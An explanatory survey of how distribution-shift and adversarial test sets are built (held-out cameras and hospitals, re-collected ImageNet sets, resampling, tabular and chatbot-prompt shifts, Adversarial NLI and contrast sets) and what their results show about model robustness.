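# Adversarial and distribution-shift test data: how it is made and what it shows about model robustness

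## Test data that differs from training data: the basic ideas

Machine-learning models learn a task from examples. An image classifier, for instance, learns to label new photographs from ones that people have already labelled. To measure its accuracy, developers usually set aside some of the labelled photographs before training and test the model on them afterwards. This held-out test set comes from the same source as the training data. Distribution-shift and adversarial test data deliberately differ from the training data. Distribution-shift data comes from places, times or groups that the training data doesn't cover, and adversarial data consists of examples that someone wrote, picked or altered because a model gets them wrong.

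Researchers use such data to measure robustness, which is roughly how much of a model's performance remains when its inputs change. In *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define robustness as consistency between training and test performance, and accept that a model that does badly on both still counts as robust. A robustness figure therefore means little without the model's accuracy.

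### What a held-out test set measures

A camera trap is an unattended camera that takes a picture when it detects heat or movement. Ecologists use hundreds of them to monitor animals, and the cameras produce more photographs than anyone can sort by hand. Suppose a park service trains a classifier on photographs from one forest, tests it on photographs held back from training, and finds that it names the animal correctly in 95% of them. The park service then uses the classifier on cameras in a second forest. The held-back photographs came from the same cameras as the training ones, so they showed the same trees, the same angles and much the same mix of species. A classifier could score well on them by learning what a deer looks like or by learning which clearing the deer come to.

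Let P(x, y) be the probability of drawing an image x with correct label y in the first forest, and let Q(x, y) be the same probability in the second. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call test data in-distribution (ID) when P and Q are equal. Otherwise it is out-of-distribution (OOD), and the difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. For a classifier f, the held-out score estimates the probability that f(x) = y when (x, y) comes from P. The park service needs the same probability when (x, y) comes from Q, and adding more held-out photographs from the first forest only makes the estimate for P more precise.

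Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the effect of a mild shift, from familiar cameras to new ones in the same region. They used 20 cameras in one part of the American Southwest, so the animals and plants stayed much the same. They trained a classifier on photographs that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days, then tested it on photographs from the same ten cameras on odd-numbered days and from nine cameras not used in training. On photographs that contained an animal, the error rate was 19.06% at the familiar cameras and 41.04% at the new ones. Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, found a similar drop in performance with Canadian data. The best of their six networks was 95.6% accurate at familiar locations and 68.7% accurate at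 unfamiliar ones.

Those models are old, and newer ones do far better at some sites but not at others. BioCLIP 2, trained on a very broad collection of biological images and text, can identify species in a camera's images without any training on that camera. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested it on 546 cameras, telling it in advance which species to expect. It was more than 90% accurate at 161 of them and between 50% and 80% accurate at another 162. They also found that the images from a single camera change over time, as seasons alter the background and animals come and go.

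Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, adapted an open classifier to British wildlife. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.993 on held-out images and about 0.84 on photographs from a separate citizen-science archive. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives each species equal weight. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the first is for single animals cut out of photographs and the second is for whole photographs. Still, nobody could have predicted the errors on the archive from the near-perfect held-out score. Training on ten times as many images of the familiar kind barely changed the archive score (0.839 against 0.838).

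Many developers do not test their models on data that differs from the training data. Alsini (2026), in *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, reviewed 201 journal articles on automated camera-trap analysis and found that 62% included such a test, a share that has not risen since 2020. When studies measured a loss in performance, it ranged from six to nearly seventy points on the study's own metric. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) therefore calls for testing models at unseen sites before anyone uses them in the field.

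### What can change between training and use

We can factor the joint distribution P(x, y) as either P(x) P(y | x) or P(y) P(x | y). The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between training and test data and which stays the same.

Under covariate shift, P(x) differs from Q(x) while P(y | x) = Q(y | x). The inputs change in frequency or appearance, but the correct label for a given input stays the same. For example, the second forest may have darker undergrowth and cameras nearer the ground, but a photo of a fox taken there should still be labelled "fox". *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of species identification in Colombia, lists background vegetation, infrared lighting and camera placement among the things that can change independently of the species.

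Under label shift, P(y) differs from Q(y) while P(x | y) = Q(x | y). Each species looks the same as before, but some have become more common and others rarer. This changes how ambiguous images should be classified, because by Bayes' rule Q(y | x) is proportional to P(y | x) × Q(y) / P(y). Suppose a blurred night photograph fits a roe deer and a fallow deer equally well. If the two species are equally common in the first forest, the chance that it shows a roe deer is 0.5. If roe deer are nine times as common as fallow deer in the second forest, the chance there is 0.9, and a classifier trained on the first forest will label too many such animals as fallow deer. Fergus encountered an extreme case, in which the adapted classifier labelled 407 images of roe deer as fallow deer in an archive that contained no fallow deer. The same training recipe on a newer base model cut the number to 126, so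 poor recognition also contributed to the errors.

Finally, P(y | x) itself can change, so that the same input has a different correct label. Many writers call this concept shift. (Label shift also changes P(y | x) for ambiguous inputs, as in the deer example, but the rule that connects animals to names stays fixed.) A new labelling convention is enough to cause concept shift. DeepFaune, the French classifier from which Fergus started, labels every squirrel "squirrel", whereas British conservationists must distinguish the protected red squirrel from the invasive grey. The latest DeepFaune release scored 56.5% on the British archive when only the exact species counted as correct, and 91.4% on the same photographs when its own coarser labels were also accepted. Tamang and colleagues use the term "semantic shift" and include in it the appearance of classes that were absent from training.

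Moving to a new location usually combines these kinds of shift. In *SatoyamaCT* (2026), Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues trained classifiers on two Japanese regions at a time and tested them on the third. Accuracy was only 0.593 when Wakayama was the test region, compared with 0.839 and 0.816 for the other two. Raccoon dogs dominate one region, deer and wild boar dominate another, and the vegetation and cameras also differ, so the result does not show how much each difference contributed to Wakayama's low score. In Beery and colleagues' study, the overall mix of species was similar at familiar and new cameras, so label shift probably does not explain the drop in performance. Researchers can also add label shift deliberately. The experiments in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) redraw the species frequencies at random, on top of the natural differences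 between cameras.

Under pure covariate shift, one can in principle estimate accuracy under Q without collecting new test data. The method is to compute accuracy on the held-out set with each example weighted by Q(x) / P(x), so that inputs that are more common in the new setting count for more. This works only if the held-out set includes examples of every kind of input that Q contains. If the first forest never had snow, the held-out set has no photographs of foxes in snow, and weighting cannot make up for their absence.

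Much of the damage from covariate shift seems to come through spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but not in general. Training favours any pattern that lowers the error on examples from P, and relying on that pattern also improves the score on a held-out test from P. Beery and colleagues describe a commercial image tagger that recognised a cow on an alpine pasture but missed cows on a beach or gave them only vague labels, presumably because grass had been good evidence of cows in its training data.

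Their camera-trap data allows a rough check of how much the background matters. When they cropped the images to the animal, the error rate fell to 8.14% at familiar cameras and 19.56% at new ones. This cut the gap between familiar and new cameras from 22 points to about 11, which suggests that the surroundings misled the classifier, but the error rate at new cameras was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Cropping doesn't remove differences in lighting, distance and viewing angle, which may account for much of the remaining gap.

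### Average-case and worst-case tests

The second forest is an average-case test. Its photographs come from a shifted distribution Q, nobody selected them for being hard, and the score is the share the model gets right. A worst-case test uses adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone made or chose because a model gets them wrong, although a competent person would get them right.

Testers often start from an ordinary test example x and allow a set S(x) of altered versions, all close enough to x that the correct label should not change. Each alteration is called a perturbation. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test examples for which it answers correctly on every version in S(x) that the attack tries.

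A classifier can have a good average-case score and a bad worst-case score, because failures can be very rare but easy to find by searching. Suppose one in a million of the allowed alterations to each test image makes the classifier fail. A test that applies one random alteration to each of 10,000 images will almost certainly record no failures. An attacker who can search the alterations efficiently will find a failure for every image, so robust accuracy is zero.

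Adversarial robustness does not imply robustness to distribution shift either. Suppose a classifier keeps its answer whenever each pixel changes in brightness by at most 1%. That guarantee does not cover photographs from the second forest, because they are not within 1% of any photograph from the first and so lie outside S(x). If the attack finds every failure, worst-case accuracy is a lower bound on average accuracy over the same set of alterations, but not on accuracy for other inputs.

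Unlike average-case tests, worst-case tests are specific to a particular model, called the target model. People write or select adversarial examples to fool that model, or a program computes them. Inputs that all fool one classifier are a worst case for that classifier but may be only an unusual sample for another. Some adversarial examples do fool other models too, and *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that rely on this.

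Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the target model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model itself, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which change to an input would do the most harm. With black-box access, the attacker works from outside, for instance by sending inputs and observing how the model's confidence changes. Zha and colleagues also use "black-box" for an attacker who knows the model's general design but lacks its parameters and training set, while other writers reserve the term for someone who sees only outputs. A model that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against white-box ones, so a robust accuracy figure should be reported with the kind of attack used. Data poisoning changes what the model learns by planting harmful examples in its training data, so those examples are not test data.

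### Ways of producing the data

Zha and colleagues surveyed data engineering for AI systems and classed test sets as "inference data", meaning any data that a model receives after training, whether to evaluate it or to get a desired output from it. The term therefore also covers the prompts people give to language models. Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023) explain in *Data-centric AI*, a shorter companion paper, that the term usually means only the test and validation sets used to measure performance. The survey divides inference data into in-distribution evaluation, out-of-distribution evaluation and prompt engineering. Adversarial examples and shifted data both belong to out-of-distribution evaluation.

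The survey then sorts methods by how much human effort they take, roughly from manual to programmatic to learned, though its own labels are finer. It groups methods that need people under "collaboration", with full, partial or minimum participation, and the rest under "automation".

| Way of producing test data | Place in the survey's classification |
|---|---|
| Collecting data from other times, places or domains | Collaboration, full participation |
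| Assembling neighbouring video frames that look alike to people but draw inconsistent predictions | Collaboration, partial participation |
| Adding noise or blur to existing examples | Collaboration, minimum participation |
| Resampling existing data so that inputs or labels change in frequency | Automation, programmatic |
| Computing adversarial perturbations by optimisation | Automation, learning-based |
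| Synthesising a shift in inputs and labels together | Automation, learning-based |

Collections such as WILDS, by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), which includes camera-trap images, belong in the top row. The survey classes noise and blur as "manual perturbation", presumably because a person decides what to add and how much. "Programmatic" would also fit, since a program applies them by a fixed rule, as in the image test set ImageNet-C. The survey's account of out-of-distribution evaluation has no entry for people writing new examples against a target model, which is among the most labour-intensive methods.

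### Flagging unfamiliar inputs is a different task

OOD detectors flag unfamiliar inputs, whereas robustness tests measure whether a model answers correctly on them. Tamang and colleagues describe this as the difference between rejecting shifted inputs and generalising to them. Which one a user wants depends on the input. If an animal belongs to a species that the classifier has no label for, the best outcome is rejection, because no label would be correct. *Is conservation AI ready?* warns that the classifier may instead assign the most similar label it has. A fox in an unfamiliar forest does have a correct label, so a detector that flagged every photograph from that forest would be useless for counting foxes, even though it had detected the shift perfectly.

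Inoshita and colleagues scored the two abilities separately on the same Japanese data, and both got worse in Wakayama, the hardest region. They also tried having the classifier answer only when it was confident. Skipping the least certain half of the Wakayama images raised accuracy on the rest from 0.593 to 0.815, but an ecologist would have to label the skipped half.

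## Splitting and collecting real data by place, time and group

The easiest way to get shifted test data is to divide an existing dataset. Many datasets record where, when or from whom each example came, so testers can set aside some of the hospitals, cameras, years or regions and test on those alone. If no existing dataset varies in the right way, testers have to collect new examples. Both methods give real examples, so there is no risk that an alteration has changed the correct label. A low score is harder to explain, though, because the test examples may be unfamiliar to the model or may be harder for any model, whatever its training.

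### Holding out cameras and hospitals

Koh and colleagues built the ten WILDS datasets by splitting data on recorded variables. They call this variable the domain, d, and give each domain its own distribution P_d over inputs and labels. The training distribution is a mixture P = Σ p_d P_d, where p_d is the share of examples from domain d, and the test distribution is a mixture Q = Σ q_d P_d with different shares q_d. To test how a model performs at new hospitals, a tester keeps the test hospitals out of training, so that p_d = 0 wherever q_d > 0.

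A tester who cares about minorities within the training data can instead keep every domain in the training data and score each one separately. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. One WILDS dataset groups online comments by the demographic identity they mention and whether they are toxic. A classifier of toxic comments had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but its worst-group accuracy was 56.0%.

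The camera-trap dataset, iWildCam, has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras in several countries, and 182 labels, one of which is "empty". Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to a validation set for choosing the model's settings, and 48 to the OOD test. For comparison, they built an ID test from photographs that the training cameras took on other days. They kept each burst of photographs together so that nearly identical frames would not appear in both training and testing.

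ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, reached a macro-F1 of 0.470 on the ID test and 0.310 on the OOD test. Accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. The empty photographs, about a third of the total, count heavily toward accuracy but are only one of the classes that macro-F1 averages.

The hospital dataset, Camelyon17, has ten microscope slides of lymph-node tissue from breast-cancer patients at each of five Dutch hospitals. The slides are cut into small patches, and the task is to say whether a patch contains tumour. Koh and colleagues trained on three hospitals, used the fourth for validation and tested on the fifth, which they chose because its patches looked the most different. Accuracy was 93.2% on held-back patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth.

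The 23-point gap includes the effect of new slides as well as a new hospital, because the held-back patches came from the same slides as the training patches. The score at the fifth hospital also had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed. The choice of hospital matters too, although the fourth had an advantage because Koh and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training.

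That decision also affects the gap. Choosing the settings on patches from the training hospitals instead raised accuracy to 98.7% at those hospitals and lowered it to 65.8% at the fifth. The gap grew from 23 to 33 points even though the test data stayed the same.

### Separating unfamiliarity from difficulty

In another WILDS dataset, a model has to find each head of wheat in overhead photographs of fields. The training fields are in Europe, and the test fields include North American ones. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, and densely packed heads are harder to pick out. If the test fields are dense, the score will drop even for a model that trained on fields like them.

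Write A(P, Q) for the accuracy on test data from Q of a model with training data from P. The usual gap between ID and OOD accuracy then has two parts:

A(P, P) − A(P, Q) = [A(P, P) − A(Q, Q)] + [A(Q, Q) − A(P, Q)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between P and Q, with each model tested on the kind of data it trained on. The second compares two models on the same test examples, so it isolates how much performance is lost by training on P instead of Q. Measuring it requires a second model trained on as much data from Q as the first had from P. That much data from Q is rarely available, so Koh and colleagues usually mixed some of Q into the original training set instead.

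For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into training and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The extra training slide did not change how hard the test slides were, so about 12 points of the drop came from the model's unfamiliarity with that hospital. Results varied so much between runs that this figure is uncertain by several points. The researchers think it is probably an underestimate, because one slide is very little to learn from.

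Their satellite dataset can be used to estimate roughly how much of a drop in accuracy comes from the shift and how much from harder test images. The model names the type of building or land use, and its score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. A model trained on images from before 2013 scored about 57% on other images from that period and 32% on images from 2016 onwards. When some of the newer images were added to its training set, it scored 49% on the newer ones. So at least 16 of the 25 points lost came from the shift, and at most 9 from the newer images being harder.

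Koh and colleagues skipped this step for iWildCam, arguing that cameras assigned at random from a large pool should be about equally hard on both sides of the split. This is a good reason to randomise when there are hundreds of domains, but not when there are only five hospitals.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested the effects of country, year and camera separately. They trained classifiers to recognise 20 types of business from 200,000 Google StreetView photographs of shopfronts, all taken in the United States, Mexico or Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Each out-of-distribution test set changed one of these conditions and kept the other two, using photographs from 2017, from 2018, from France or from an older camera system. Error rates roughly doubled on the French photographs, where the shopfronts look different, while the older camera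 and the gap of only one or two years had little effect.

These results don't show how often real shifts do harm. Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if performance dropped substantially. They report leaving out several datasets with realistic shifts because performance didn't drop enough, including restaurant reviews split by user and by time, and road scenes split by location. The networks they tested date from 2021 or earlier, so for camera traps, Jeon and colleagues' 2026 results are a better guide to current models.

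### Collecting new photographs for old labels

ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, was the main test of image classifiers for about a decade. Several groups collected new test sets for its classes, so that anyone could test existing classifiers on them without retraining.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to collect a new test set, ImageNetV2, in the same way as the original. Like ImageNet's makers, they searched the photo site Flickr, and they looked for pictures uploaded in a similar period. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 images and asked them to pick those that belonged to a given class. The share of workers who picked an image is its selection frequency. For each class they then drew ten images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images, for a total of 10,000.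 Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new images, and the best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Chance cannot explain a drop of that size, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is about one point. Recht and colleagues also considered whether years of tuning had fitted the models to the particular images in the old test set. If so, the newest models, which came after the most tuning, should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older ones. The remaining explanation was a difference between the two sets of images.

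They found that small choices in data cleaning could produce such a difference. They drew two more test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled Flickr images, changing only the rule about selection frequency.

| Rule for choosing images from the pool | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
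| Require a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The matching later turned out to be faulty. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, pointed out that each selection frequency was estimated from only about ten workers. The raw Flickr pool contained many poor pictures, so an image picked by eight or nine workers out of ten may well be a mediocre one that scored high by chance. An original ImageNet picture with the same score is more likely to be as good as its score suggests, because ImageNet's makers had already removed the poor ones.

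They illustrate the size of the effect with a simple model. The true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet, and n workers judge each image. Matching on the estimated frequencies then produces a blend in which a fraction n / (n + α + β) follows the ImageNet distribution and the rest follows the raw pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the blend follows the raw pool. The match gets close to exact only when n is very large.

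Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the supposedly matched ones. Correcting for this difference left 3.6 points (± 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop unexplained, so about two thirds of the drop came from images that people also found less clear. A fall of a few points on a re-collected test set is therefore weak evidence that a model is fragile.

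In 2019, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues designed *ObjectNet* to have a large shift that they specified in advance. They paid workers to photograph objects in the workers' own homes, telling them which object to use, how to turn it, where to put it and where to photograph it from. They chose the rotation, background and viewpoint at random. Random placement removes spurious features such as the room around a chair. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On the shared classes, well-known networks from 2012 to 2018 performed 40–45% worse than on ImageNet.

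A reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), disputes what this drop measures. Barbu and colleagues gave the classifiers whole scenes, which often contain several objects, rather than pictures cropped to the labelled object. A classifier that named the table under a teapot was therefore marked wrong, even if it could recognise teapots. ImageNet pictures can also contain several objects, so clutter explains some of the drop only if ObjectNet pictures are more cluttered. The reanalysis suggests that they are but does not establish it.

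Barbu and colleagues released no training set, and their terms forbid tuning a model on the images. They also put a one-pixel red border around each picture so that copies would be easy to spot if they ended up in training data scraped from the web.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested a change of medium with ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions), a set of 30,000 images in 200 ImageNet classes. It contains the kinds of images, such as paintings and drawings, that ImageNet's makers had told their workers to exclude. The researchers searched mainly on Flickr for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery" and "tattoo". Paid workers picked out the correct results, and graduate students checked them. The researchers left out classes that would be unfair to test this way, since hardly anyone can tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. ResNet-50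 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, an older test set of sketches of ImageNet's classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the "pirate ship" class, which ImageNet-Sketch's collectors had gathered incorrectly, before adding the drawings. Some of a model's drop in accuracy on the original ImageNet-Sketch may therefore come from errors in the data.

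Whether a rendition counts as out-of-distribution depends on the model's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a network pretrained on about a billion Instagram images scored better, but they did not attribute this to general robustness, because Instagram has many drawings. The same caveat applies to current models trained on web-scale data, so the large drops reported in 2019 and 2020 apply to networks trained on little besides ImageNet photographs.

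### Changing the mix of existing examples

Testers can also create a shift by resampling their existing examples in different proportions. To produce label shift, they choose new label frequencies Q(y) and draw each example with a probability proportional to Q(y) / P(y), where P(y) is the label's original frequency. The model's accuracy a_y on each class y stays the same, so its overall accuracy becomes Σ Q(y) a_y.

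Suppose a medical test set has 9,000 negative and 1,000 positive cases, and a model is right on 95% of the negatives and 60% of the positives. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If we keep all the positives but only 1,000 randomly drawn negatives, accuracy falls 14 points, to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. The model still gives each patient the same answer. The original mix hid its weakness on positive cases because they made up only a tenth of the set. A model that called everyone negative would score 90% on the first mix and 50% on the second.

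A tester can create covariate shift in a similar way, by resampling on some feature of the input. Drawing night-time photographs three times as often gives a darker test set. This may also change the label frequencies, because some animals come out mainly at night. Resampling also makes the results less precise. The even mix above uses only 2,000 of the 10,000 cases, and a rare group with a large weight may consist of a few dozen examples, each counted many times.

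Researchers also use this method to remove an unwanted shift. Koh and colleagues balanced Camelyon17 so that half the patches from every hospital contain tumour, so a difference in tumour rates cannot explain the drop at the fifth hospital. They did not balance iWildCam, which makes its two sets of unfamiliar cameras hard to compare. Accuracy was higher on the test cameras (71.6%) than on the validation cameras (62.7%), partly because the test cameras took more photographs with no animal in them. Macro-F1 was lower on the test cameras (0.310) than on the validation cameras (0.374).

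### Tables of loans, patients and voters

Much of the data that banks, hospitals and governments use comes in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) splits 15 such datasets by a recorded variable and compares 19 methods on yes-or-no prediction tasks. The table below shows the change from ID to OOD accuracy on eight of the tasks for a well-tuned model of a standard kind that combines many small decision trees.

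| What the model predicts | Variable that separates training from test | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil's next answer is correct | School | −34.49 |
| Whether a borrower repays a home-equity loan (HELOC) | Outside estimate of the borrower's risk | −22.58 |
| Whether a person on a low income has public health insurance | Disability status | −14.46 |
| Whether a college has a low completion rate | Type of institution | −11.16 |
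| Whether an intensive-care patient dies in hospital | Type of insurance | −6.30 |
| Whether a person has diabetes | Race | −4.48 |
| Whether a person voted for president | Region | −2.58 |
| Whether a worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | −1.25 |

The tasks in the top four rows have the largest drops of all 15, and the frequency of "yes" also changes most between training and test in these four. Across all tasks and models, the size of the drop correlated with the change in label frequencies (0.71). Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the drop and their measures of covariate shift or concept shift. Some of these losses may therefore resemble the fall from 91.5% to 77.5%, in which the model does no worse on either class. The loan task almost guarantees a label shift, since an estimate of a borrower's risk is meant to predict repayment.

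As with WILDS, the selection favours drops. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which good standard models showed a statistically significant gap.

Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of model for this sort of data. They are trained in advance on a very large number of tables, many of them artificial. Given labelled rows from a new task as context, they predict the labels of the remaining rows without further training. *Empirical Evaluation Of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks: loan repayment, voting, and high levels of lead in children's blood.

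They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The reported gaps between ID and OOD data ran from 0.003 to 0.060. These gaps are not evidence that foundation models cope better than decision trees did, even though the decision trees lost as much as 22.58 points of accuracy, because ROC-AUC and accuracy react differently to label shift. ROC-AUC always compares one positive with one negative, so a change in how common positives are does not affect it. This may be why the loan task had only the second-largest gap here, after the lead task, when it had by far the largest of the three accuracy losses in TableShift.

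The study is also small. The ID test for loans has only 278 rows, so sampling error alone can shift a ROC-AUC near 0.72 by about 0.03, as large as many of the gaps. Two of the nine models, TabFM and LimiX, have no results for voting because they needed too much computing power. Loza and colleagues conclude that every model did worse on shifted data, but they also report some negative gaps, which mean that a model did slightly better on it.

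### Prompts from real users

The prompts a chatbot receives change as new users arrive and existing users learn what it can do. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, applied the hold-out method to such prompts in a framework they call LENS. They used the roughly 479,000 English conversations in WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote.

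They split these by one variable at a time. For time, they cut the log into 12 consecutive periods. For users, they formed eight groups by how early a person first appeared and how many prompts that person sent per day. For location, they used nine cities and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo. Pairing training sets with test sets from a different period, user group or location gave 192 settings: 64 by time, 56 by user group and 72 by location.

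Seegmiller and Preum isolated the effect of a shift by comparing two models on the same test prompts. One model was fine-tuned (trained further) on prompts and answers from a different period, group or place. The other, which they call the oracle, was fine-tuned on data from the same source as the test prompts, but not on the test prompts themselves. They fine-tuned three base models on each of 27 shifted training sets, which produced 81 models in addition to the oracles. For 100 prompts in each setting, GPT-4o judged which of the two answers was better.

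| Split | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 88% | 1% |

The rest were mostly ties. Seegmiller and Preum summarise the result as a "73% average loss", the average of the three figures in the middle column. This means that the shifted model lost 73% of its head-to-head comparisons with the oracle, not that its accuracy fell by 73% or that 73% of its answers were bad. A judge who slightly preferred the oracle's answer every time would produce a loss rate of 100%, and the study has no separate measure of how good either answer was.

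The contrast between the rows is hard to attribute to the prompts alone. By MAUVE, which measures the similarity of two collections of text on a scale from 0 to 1, the user groups were slightly more alike (about 0.61) than the time periods (0.54), yet losses between user groups were twice as frequent. One likely reason is that the training sets for the time split overlap in the periods they cover. For example, a model trained on periods 0 to 3 competes with one trained on periods 0 to 7. In the other two splits, the models were trained on entirely separate groups or places.

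Repeated prompts may also help an oracle for a user group. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often send the same template with small changes. They removed exact duplicates, but near-copies could still appear in both the oracle's training data and the test data. Language probably matters for the location split, since one of their sample prompts from Paris is in French despite the English filter.

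The base models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, all small and old by the standards of late 2026. They can show what happens when a company fine-tunes a small model for one group of users and then offers it to another, as it might for customer service or medical advice. In that situation, the choice of fine-tuning data clearly affects which answers the judge prefers. The 14-billion-parameter model lost about as often as the 7-billion one, but a doubling in size is too narrow a range to reveal a trend. A frontier model learns from far more varied prompts, so few users would be as unfamiliar to it as the Tokyo users were to a model fine-tuned only on Californians' prompts. Measuring its losses in the same way would require two versions that differ only in whose prompts they learned from.

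## People writing and selecting examples that a model gets wrong

Data from a new hospital or a fresh set of photographs may or may not be hard for a model. Testers who want hard examples can pay people to write ones that fool the model, or search a large pool for ones it gets wrong. Either method will almost certainly produce a difficult test set, but it will also pick up examples that count as errors only because the answer key is wrong.

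### Writing examples against a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked people to write examples that a series of target models would get wrong. The models' task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage implies the statement (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Each round of collection had four steps.

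1. A paid online worker receives a passage and a label, and writes a statement that fits the label.
2. The target model labels the statement at once, and the worker sees how probable it considered each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
3. If the model is wrong, the worker suggests why, and two other people check the label. A third person breaks a tie, and the researchers discard examples on which the writer and the checkers still disagree.
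4. The researchers build a test set from verified failures only. They add the other examples, including ones the model got right, to the training data, train a stronger model and start the next round against it.

One passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A worker asked to contradict the passage wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model labeled this as entailment. One checker labeled it neutral, but the other two agreed with the worker, so the example was kept.

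The first target was BERT-Large, a language model from 2018. For the next two rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of the stronger RoBERTa from different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.

| Round | Target model | Model disagreed with the writer | Checkers confirmed the failure | Share of disagreements confirmed |
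|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% |
| 2 | RoBERTa copies | 16.59% | 8.07% | 49% |
| 3 | RoBERTa copies, also trained on round 2 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 49% |

The models became harder to fool. Workers needed 3.4 tries on average in the first round and 6.4 in each later round. The confirmed rate rose slightly in round 3 because of new kinds of passage, such as news, fiction and court transcripts. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.92%.

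Checking ruled out about half of the apparent failures in the last two rounds. An expert examined 500 checked examples from each round and found only 3–4% ambiguous or debatable, so the checking seems to have removed most of the bad ones.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this loop into a public web platform for NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. Confirmed failures made up 33% to 44% of the examples collected, depending on the task. The NLI figure, 33%, looks inconsistent with the rates in the table above, since nearly all of the data is the same. The difference is probably because the earlier rates count every attempt, whereas *Dynabench* counts only the examples that went into the dataset.

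The platform also let researchers vary who wrote the examples and how. For hate speech, Kiela and colleagues hired and trained analysts instead of using casual online workers. For sentiment, they asked some workers to invent a sentence and others to edit one from a real review. The workers who edited usually made substantial changes, and their sentences were more linguistically varied than the invented ones.

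These examples are expensive. Each one in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in two earlier NLI datasets, and the cost rises as models improve and more attempts fail. Collection can also cycle through the same weaknesses if workers concentrate on the newest one while the model loses what it learned from earlier rounds. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommend testing on every past round as well as the latest. *Dynatask* (2022) later extended the platform to let researchers set up their own tasks.

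### Editing test items until the label changes

In SNLI, one of those two earlier NLI datasets, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in statements that the passage implies. A model can learn that the word "cat" means "not entailment" and do well on a test set with the same pattern. A person can expose this shortcut by keeping the word "cat" and changing the rest of the example until entailment is the right answer.

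Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made this into a general method. An expert, ideally one of the people who built the dataset, takes a test item x with label y and writes similar items x′, usually with a different correct label y′. A contrast set is a sample from the labelled items within some small distance ε of x:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

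Text has no agreed distance d, so the expert judges what counts as a small edit. In one example, the expert reworded a few phrases of a negative film review, changing the claim that the film failed to connect with its audience to a claim that it connected deeply.

Unlike an adversarial example, a contrast set changes the correct label, so it reveals when a model keeps its answer but should switch. The expert also writes it without consulting a model, so it isn't tailored to one model's weaknesses.

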